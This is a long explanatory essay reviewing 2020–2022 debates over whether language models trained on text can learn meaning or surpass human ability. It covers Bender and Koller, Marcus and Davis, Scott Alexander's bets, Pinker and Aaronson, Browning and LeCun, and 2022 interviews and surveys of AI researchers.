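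The prediction depended on a weak argument that no amount of text would let the octopus keep giving sensible answers without learning meaning. Bender and Koller reasoned that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that finds a rule doesn't need to memorize every case, as the networks that grokked clock arithmetic show. The octopus also had very little relevant text to learn from, since A and B mostly exchanged trivial notes, while GPT-3's training text must have contained plenty about bears, sticks and weapons. A is asking only for words, so the words of people who have fought off bears might be enough.

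Two other thought experiments are harder to answer. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of a program running, has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous and unfair to make the point that the training data lacks the information needed to pass them.

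The code on GitHub does include unit tests, however, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a model could learn something about the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They count this as partial grounding, a link between form and something outside it. But the web is full of similar material, such as questions with answers and sums with results. If all of that counts as grounding, GPT-3 did not train on pure form, and the argument applies much less to it.

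### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the skeptics their most famous phrase. A stochastic parrot is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen, using probabilities but no meaning. ("Stochastic" means random.)

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mainly about the energy, money and research effort that ever larger language models require, and the harm they can do by repeating the prejudices in their training text. Much of that harm depends on people finding the output convincing. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them". The paper doesn't forecast what language models will be unable to do, though people soon used the phrase "stochastic parrots" to dismiss them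 as incapable.

The paper even assumes that large models were beating tests of language understanding. It questions whether anyone was learning from this how to build machines that do understand, and denies that the models understood anything. One reason is that models had exploited accidental cues in the tests. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well at judging arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that the telltale words pointed equally often to either answer, its score fell to chance.

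*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* claims that a model's text has no grounding in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This claim is at least partly testable. The lack of such exchanges is a reason to doubt that a model has intentions, but a model might still learn about the world from text written for others.

The ChessFormer networks are a small counterexample. They never saw a board, but they could hardly have played so well without tracking the pieces. By Bender and Koller's own standard, a system that has learned what a programming language means can run code written in it. By a similar standard, the networks had learned from form alone a good part of what chess notation means, although a chessboard is much simpler than the real world.

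### A mindless path

David Chalmers started from the same facts as Bender and Koller but was much more hopeful. In Zimmermann and colleagues' collection, also from July 2020, he wrote that GPT-3's training is mindless because it only analyzes the statistics of language. He argued that doing this really well nonetheless takes some of the capacities of general intelligence, and that GPT-3 was developing glimmers of them. To Chalmers, this suggested "a potential mindless path" to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

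One of his examples was a kind of letter puzzle. If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to? Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing Copycat, a program that solves such puzzles well. GPT-3 answered this one with iijjll. It did reasonably well on these puzzles without any training for the purpose, though not as well as Copycat.

Chalmers expected language models to have limits in principle, such as in perception and action, and suggested coupling them to other systems that could overcome those limits. He left open whether a purely verbal system could understand happiness or anger, and suspected that GPT-3's successors would force people to split the concept of understanding into several. His disagreement with Bender and Koller is therefore smaller than it looks. Bender and Koller could keep their definition of meaning even if the mindless path led to a system that could do everything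 a person can do at a keyboard, though they would have to give up their prediction about the Turing test.

### Six questions that GPT-3 got wrong

That August, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3's performance directly. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, report that OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so a colleague ran their prompts for them. They published six failures:

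| Situation in the prompt | GPT-3's continuation |
|---|---|
| Someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it | "You are now dead." |
| A dining table is wider than the doorway | Cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half |
| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court |
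| Someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are | "I have a lot of clothes." |
| Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he has one | He will get a top, and Janet says she will get him one |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which is a bad idea | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor, and then someone founds a cremation association |

Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 made these mistakes because it learns how people use words but nothing about the world. In their view, it wrote "You are now dead" because similar phrases often follow sentences such as "You are very thirsty. So you drink it," whereas an intelligent system would work out whether grape juice is dangerous.

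But GPT-3 could have learned that grape juice is harmless and still predicted a death. People seldom write about someone who sniffs a drink and can't smell anything unless the drink matters to the story. When Marcus and Davis rephrased the question as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one, though a guess would have been right half the time. They answered that you can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. Codex, similarly, wrote worse code than it was capable of when its prompt contained bugs.

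The six failures were not typical of the whole experiment. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 157 tests, based on about 80 examples, almost all of which were run at two settings. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 tests, failed in 70 and gave flawed answers in 16. The 45% success rate supports the claim that GPT-3 was unreliable but is hard to reconcile with the claim that it never inferred anything about the world.

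### The same prompts, two years later

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the six prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 for his post *My Bet*. According to Davis and Marcus, it got four right and gave a questionable answer to a fifth. It now answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. Marcus reproduces its new answer about the bathing suit in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. It answered that a bathing suit would not normally be appropriate in court, and gave a way the lawyer might explain wearing one.

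Some people suspected that OpenAI was fixing individual answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a blog post from March 2022, describes asking GPT-3 to explain odd correlations with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once rambled about corn, krill and North Korean cell phones, but now it sensibly answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. A more ordinary explanation for the change is that in January OpenAI had made InstructGPT, which had extra training on people's ratings, the standard version. If so, the better answers are weak evidence for Alexander's view that size solves such problems, because the improvement may not have come from size.

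Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he still took their failures as a sign that purely statistical AI was a dead end. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis could find many failures in its reasoning about objects, time and causes with only a day's access. Alexander declined the bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed.

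Marcus predicted that models would keep failing some questions, while Alexander predicted that later models would answer most of the questions earlier ones had failed. Suppose a skeptic collects 100 questions that one model fails, and the next model answers 90 of them. The skeptic can try thousands of new questions and soon find another 100 failures. Both predictions could keep coming true in this way until models were far more reliable than people. The failure rate on questions chosen before anyone had seen the answers would be a better measure.

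GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. Commenters discussed whether it had learned the answers from the web, where Marcus's examples had been for years. One guessed that OpenAI had not deliberately trained GPT-4 on the examples and that it would do about as well on new ones of similar difficulty.

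### A bet about pictures

In June 2022, Alexander made a bet about AI image generation. DALL-E 2 could match the general feel of a prompt but couldn't follow complex instructions, such as to draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid on the right. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most problems of this kind. A commenter named Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world. In a comment quoted in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Vitor wrote that truly solving them "seems AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

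Alexander and Vitor settled on five prompts, which the data-labeling company Surge AI lists. One asks for a stained-glass image of a library, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if a model got three of the five right by 1 June 2025, with ten tries at each. He claimed victory with Google's Imagen after three months, but an independent evaluation found that its pictures fell short. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney failed in January 2024. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reports that ChatGPT 4o succeeded. This took nearly three years, though he had first expected it to take a few months. Vitor conceded but, according to *Open Thread 390*, complained that Alexander had behaved badly, in part by slightly changing the terms.

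In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming he had won the bet. But he denied that AI had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to understand and build wholes in terms of their parts. He also suspected that the prompts had entered the training data. Alexander replied that the model succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty.

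Image generators don't test the claim about text alone, because they learn from pictures with captions. The captions supply the link between words and pictures that Bender and Koller left out of their photograph test.

### Extrapolating text and being intelligent

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a broader argument the same month, and Aaronson (2022) published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker called GPT-3 "unquestionably awesome at its designed-in goal of extrapolating text". But he wrote that the main purpose of human language is to express and perceive intentions, and that GPT-3 had no way to do either. He added that people aren't particularly good at extrapolating text, which experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues confirmed about two months later. If extrapolating text and communicating intentions are such different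 skills, a model's success at predicting text is a poor guide to how close it is to human ability.

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he thought the idea of general intelligence was meaningless. On this view, there is no single human level at which a model's abilities could stop.

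He did make some predictions about performance. Asked whether every larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, he answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought huge training sets at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He also wrote that no one was using GPT-3 for email, articles or legal briefs except to show how well it could imitate them, whereas people now use language models for all three.

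Aaronson had no definition of general intelligence either, but thought an example would be enough. His example was an AI that thinks just as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. General relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, would take it about four days. Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", that speed hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and that experiments still take time. Aaronson answered that the AI would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among the theories as well as the extra speed.

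The example also applies to the other versions of the imitation ceiling. A model only as capable as the best author in its training data could still do a thousand years of that author's thinking in one year. Aaronson expected to know much more by the end of the decade, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. They produced such proofs in 2026, after training that went well beyond predicting text.

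### Language as a narrow channel

In August 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *AI and the limits of language* in response to a Google engineer's recent claim that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person. They argued that language itself was the problem, and that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe".

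Browning and LeCun accept part of the optimistic case. They agree that a puzzle usually has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a model has to learn skills such as explaining jokes and solving word problems to predict the right ones. Gwern had argued much the same in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Browning and LeCun grant that this brings some genuine understanding, but call it shallow, like that of a student who has picked up a professor's jargon.

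These essays argue that text prediction will fall short of human level because language carries only a small part of what people know. Language is good at expressing objects, their properties and the relations between them, but bad at describing irregular shapes, the workings of a complicated mechanism or the movements of a surfer. People can still communicate with it because they share an understanding of the world that they don't need to put into words.

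This argument is good for surfing but weaker for mathematics, where people have already written down most of what matters. If the problem is that text can't convey some knowledge, the limit should depend on the subject. A model trained on text might be very bad at repairing a bicycle and still be better than any mathematician at finding proofs.

Browning and LeCun wrote that language models have the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph, but even GPT-2 could take in several paragraphs at once. They also wrote that a model can explain long division without being able to perform it. That is fair for a model that must answer immediately, but less fair for one that can write out the steps.

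### The design or the training task

In the summer of 2020, two AI safety researchers gave reasons to doubt that text prediction could reach human level, and their reasons didn't depend on what meaning is. Steven Byrnes, in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, suggested that the brain understands what it senses by searching for a model that would produce it. A longer search can give a better result, as when you stare at a picture until you notice a camouflaged animal. A transformer might learn to imitate this search, but it processes each token in a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). Byrnes wrote that if those layers cover only the first 100 milliseconds or so of the search, "that's all you can ever get".

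He also doubted that a GPT-N could properly use an unfamiliar concept, such as quantum capacitance, after reading one good explanation of it, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. Browning and LeCun's complaint mattered less to him. He thought GPT-3 probably lacked a body and vision only because OpenAI hadn't got around to adding them.

The limit on layers mattered less than it seemed, because a model can get around it by writing out its steps. GPT-3 would go through 96,000 layers while writing 1,000 tokens of working. The difficulty with new concepts has been more persistent. A model can use a concept explained in its prompt, but its parameters stay the same, so it doesn't remember the concept in the next conversation. Byrnes gave the post "very low confidence" and almost deleted it. In a 2023 note, he warned readers not to assume that he still agrees with even most of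 it.

Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) attributed the limit to the training task. Like Sutskever two years later, Ngo pointed out that chess had turned out not to require general intelligence. He inferred that networks become good at exactly what their training rewards, and that few tasks may reward general intelligence. He called this the hard paths hypothesis, as opposed to the easy paths hypothesis, that many tasks would lead to general intelligence. For example, a model might need to learn from thousands or millions of scientific theories before it could produce new ones instead of repeating existing science.

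Ngo pointed out a bias in the evidence from human evolution, which seems to show that an ordinary environment is enough to produce general intelligence. Anyone who can ask the question lives where general intelligence did evolve, so they don't see the places where it failed to.

Gwern objected in the comments that researchers weren't short of tasks. Nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good simulator, and GPT-3 hadn't trained on all of its text even once. Ngo replied that the question was whether better tasks would bring much faster progress. For example, he raised the possibility of marking which reasoning in GPT-3's training text was good.

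Byrnes also commented on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. He thought the problem with GPT-3 was its design rather than its environment, and expected that a better design would become an AGI by training on the same text. Ngo found it plausible that training on language alone would level off before any GPT-N could reason.

Later events fit Ngo's view better. Developers taught models to reason at length largely by changing the training to reward correct results, and at least some of these models, including DeepSeek-R1, are still transformers. But this doesn't show that text prediction would have levelled off, because developers made the change before finding out whether it would.

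### What the skeptics say now

Whether language models understand anything is still in dispute, partly because people can interpret any success in two ways. In 2020, Bender and Koller discussed translation programs that learned from separate texts in two languages, without any translations. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their own conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. People can say the same about passing a medical exam or writing a mathematical proof. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, survey the arguments on both sides and propose a broader science of intelligence to make progress on them.

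Gary Marcus's position is mostly about performance. He has since said his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up the training data would not by itself solve reasoning or hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). This is narrower than the 2020 claim that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". It is also hard to refute, because the models that reason well have had a great deal of other training.

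LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that aims to build AI that understands the physical world. He objects to learning from text alone, but he accepts prediction as a way to learn. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he recalls advocating self-supervised learning for many years. In this kind of training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as they do in next-token prediction.

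Bender has not softened her position, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines". But the leading chatbots now train on images as well as text, and can answer questions such as how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a system with this kind of grounding in images could conceivably learn meaning, so their argument about training on text alone can't show that today's chatbots haven't learned any.

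## What AI researchers said in interviews and a survey in 2022

People who write essays and forum posts usually have a case to make, so their writing is a poor guide to how common a belief is. In the first half of 2022, two projects surveyed or interviewed much larger groups of researchers about the future of AI. Neither included a question on whether a model trained on human text could surpass the people who wrote it, so nobody knows how many researchers believed in an imitation ceiling. But the answers give some idea of how common related beliefs were, and a few interviewees came close to making a version of the argument.

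### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted agreed to talk, so the 92 aren't a random sample of the field. Gates thought those who agreed tended to be friendly people who had time and wanted to help, discuss their work or earn the fee. Only 28 of the 97 worked in industry, even part of the time, and only about a dozen specialised in language, so few of them had probably built a model like GPT-3.

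Gates reminded the interviewees of what GPT-3 could do, then asked whether AI would ever be able to replace people in all current jobs, and if so when. Gates said that scaling might be enough or might hit a limit that required a new approach, and asked for an answer regardless of the route. An interviewee who was sure that later GPT models would stop at human level could therefore give the same date as one who saw no limit.

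At some point in the conversation, 75% of the interviewees said that such AI would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.) Another 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. That reason is consistent with every version of the imitation ceiling, but also with doubts unrelated to human text. None of the language specialists expected such AI within 50 years, but there were too few of them to generalize about their field.

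The project's main findings don't include a count for any version of the argument, so interviewees' views on human data have to be found in the transcripts. Eleven interviewees agreed in advance to share theirs, and 72 more agreed later, for a total of 83.

### A neuroscientist's doubts

An anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* thought that current methods were very unlikely to lead to general AI and that it was probably more than 50 years away. Asked about scaling, they said that each advance takes many steps, any of which could turn out to impose "a fundamental ceiling" on what current technology can do. This ceiling could be at any level, and it doesn't result from people having written the training text.

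Two of the interviewee's other remarks are closer to the versions in the forum debates. The interviewee said that training time and the size and quality of the training data tend to limit these algorithms. This resembles the data-supply version, but the interviewee didn't say that people had written too little, and suggested new hardware as a remedy. The forecasts of when text would run out came months later. The interviewee also expected general intelligence to require a system that has a body and that perceives and learns at the same time. This is a version of the argument in which the cap is below human level, similar to the one Browning and LeCun published that August.

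The interviewee granted that AI was improving exponentially, but pointed out that every curve that levels off looks exponential at the start. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first roughly doubles with each step. After three steps, it reaches 7.5 if it will level off at 100, and 7.9 if it will level off at 1,000. Early progress is therefore weak evidence about whether there is a ceiling, and it can't show that one is near. The interviewee also admitted to not wanting to do research on scaling, which might have biased the answer.

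Other interviewees expected much more. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates records a conversation from 2 February 2022 with a machine-learning researcher who agreed to be named. Duvenaud guessed that in five or ten years, expensive AI systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with people. After another five or ten years, he said, AI might use as much computing power as the brains of the 10,000 most influential people, and everything would change quickly. He added that it could easily take 10 or 20 years longer.

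Duvenaud also expected AI to become stronger than humans eventually, but the first part of this forecast doesn't depend on that. Once developers have one fairly expert system, they can copy its output as often as they like. So even if imitating humans limited AI to the level of a good lawyer, that limit would do little to protect lawyers' jobs.

### GPT-3's many personalities

Another anonymous transcript, labelled 7ujun, has the most discussion of imitation. Responding to the fear that GPT-3 might wake up and turn against humanity, the interviewee said it had many personalities because it had learned from many people who disagree with one another. The interviewee asked how much the other personalities would interfere if one of them tried to plan and carry out something in the world, whether killing everyone or something mundane. The interviewee thought GPT-3 was far too incoherent to be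 this kind of threat.

This limit would apply even if every personality were an expert, unlike the one in the average-author version. For example, if GPT-3 had a 10% chance at each step of switching to a personality with different aims, it would complete a 50-step plan without switching only about once in 200 attempts.

Gates suggested training a model on one person's writing. The interviewee replied that this would take an enormous amount of text. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for 50 years would produce about 23 million tokens, and GPT-3 trained on roughly 13,000 times as many. Gwern, who commented on the transcript, thought that even a model that learned much more efficiently would fail, because people never write down most of what they know. Gwern's own writing, for example, contained far less about George Washington than Gwern had learned. A recording of everything a person sees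 and hears could supply the missing knowledge, but it would also contain the words of everyone they had read or listened to, so the model would again learn many personalities.

Gwern agreed that GPT-3 resembled a collection of agents drawn at random from the internet, but thought the interviewee was mostly wrong about how hard it is to make such a system consistent. With an empty prompt, GPT-3 will seldom imitate the same person twice. A prompt such as "Hitler says" specifies whom to imitate in about four tokens, which Gwern estimated at less than 40 bits of information. In principle, 40 bits are enough to identify one person among about a trillion, far more than have ever lived.

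Gwern also tried the prompt "Gwern says". The model continued it by recommending the Sequences, a collection of essays on rationality, which it attributed to Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky wrote most of the essays, so the output matched roughly the right community but was factually wrong. Gwern conceded that the model hadn't identified Gwern very precisely, but thought that a series of approximate Gwerns could easily continue each other's projects, especially if the prompt included a record of their plans.

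Gwern's other reply was that consistency matters less than it seems, because a few big decisions settle most of the small ones. Anyone who suddenly became a chief executive would probably deal with whatever problem a subordinate had just brought in, regardless of who they had been the day before. Gwern also predicted that most people, if suddenly put in Gwern's place, would soon walk to the bathroom, because Gwern had drunk tea a few hours earlier.

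Gwern's replies are convincing about whether a model can consistently imitate one writer, but they don't show how well GPT-3 did so. GPT-3 could take in only about 2,000 tokens, so a long plan would drop out of its input unless someone kept putting it back into the prompt. Another commenter expected developers to make their systems more coherent anyway, because incoherence made them less useful. Developers have evidently done so, since a model can't write a 62-page proof if it keeps changing what it is trying to prove. But that coherence may come from the models' later training.

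### Sutskever on breadth and depth

Unlike most of Gates's interviewees, Ilya Sutskever had helped to build GPT-3. On Clearer Thinking in October 2022, he described what it does as "a reflection and interpolation of things that people do in text". He was explaining that a model that only predicts words can also summarise and converse because people do these things in writing. Out of context, the quotation could be mistaken for the training-data version of the argument.

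Later in the interview, he argued that a system can memorise its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. His example was Bayesian inference, an idealised way of learning that considers every function that fits the data and averages their predictions, giving more weight to functions that seemed more plausible beforehand. Suppose three equally plausible curves pass exactly through the points on y = x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and predict 5.9, 6.2 and 6.7 at x = 2.5. Each curve fits the training points perfectly, and the average prediction is 6.27, close to the correct 6.25. Neural networks only approximate this averaging, and the example doesn't cover values far outside the data, where the post on GPT-N and interpolation predicted that networks would fail.

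Sutskever thought the GPT models could talk fairly well about almost any topic and probably knew every English word, yet made mistakes that no person would make. He said people know fewer topics but know them "far, far more deeply", and that someone who studied a single topic could still get further than GPT-3. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that GPT-3 was already superintelligent in its vocabulary and range of knowledge, Sutskever agreed.

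This description makes it hard to place GPT-3 above or below a single human level, because it had passed people in breadth while it was still unsettled whether it could match them in depth. Sutskever expected later GPTs to gain depth as well, though he called the gap almost a difference in kind. He gave no date and no reason why depth should stop at expert level. The only lasting gap he named was in subjects with too little good data, such as chess.

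He also said that a GPT improves when its developers feed it random web pages, but a person might hardly benefit from them, and people go to great lengths to find exactly the text they need. He took this as a sign that training could be much better. He was more cautious about the common claim that people learn from far less data. He said the fair comparison is between a 20-year-old and a model that has finished its training, because both can build on what they already know. He still thought people learned faster.

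Sutskever also thought that so many researchers doubted neural networks because people who work with a system every day feel its limitations keenly and come to believe, by intuition, that it will never overcome them. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he had an obvious interest in the view that neural networks would overcome their limitations. But his explanation would fit the caution of Gates's language specialists. A larger group of language researchers had shown similar doubts that spring.

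### The survey of language researchers

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 480 people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies programs that handle human language. The published results, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main publications since 2019, about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

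Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, with no neutral option, and then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The table shows three of the results most relevant to the claim that text prediction caps AI at human level.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
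| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%, and Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint. If everyone had known the true figure, the average guess would have been 10%, so the method can't explain an average of 47%. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models gave a misleading picture of what the field believed. People who presented themselves as lone dissenters when they wrote against scaling in 2022 probably held the majority view, at least among language researchers.

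The other 83% did not necessarily believe in an imitation ceiling. The statement was about "any" important problem, so someone who expected scaling to solve 99 problems out of 100 had to disagree. Someone who did believe in a ceiling at human level could still have agreed with it, because a program that translates and summarises as well as a person would solve many of the field's practical problems. More than 72% of respondents thought the field focused too much on scale, but 57% thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. About half thought some important problems would require representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory, and about half said the same of other structure designed by experts.

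Respondents split almost evenly on the statement about text alone, which was the survey's closest test of the below-human version. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other data. If everyone who agreed with the first statement also agreed with the second, about a third of those who denied that a text-only model could understand language thought that other kinds of data could make the difference, as Bender and Koller had allowed. The rest must have had some other objection. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

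At least 15% of respondents seem to have thought that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that no text-only test could measure its understanding.

The even split on text-only models may partly reflect who answered. Of the respondents in the United States, 61% thought such a model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Adjusting for that difference alone would lower the overall figure from 51% to about 46%. This correction is rough because many members don't publish often enough to have qualified for the survey. It also can't account for the 37% of respondents who found the survey through Twitter, where much of the argument about large models took place.
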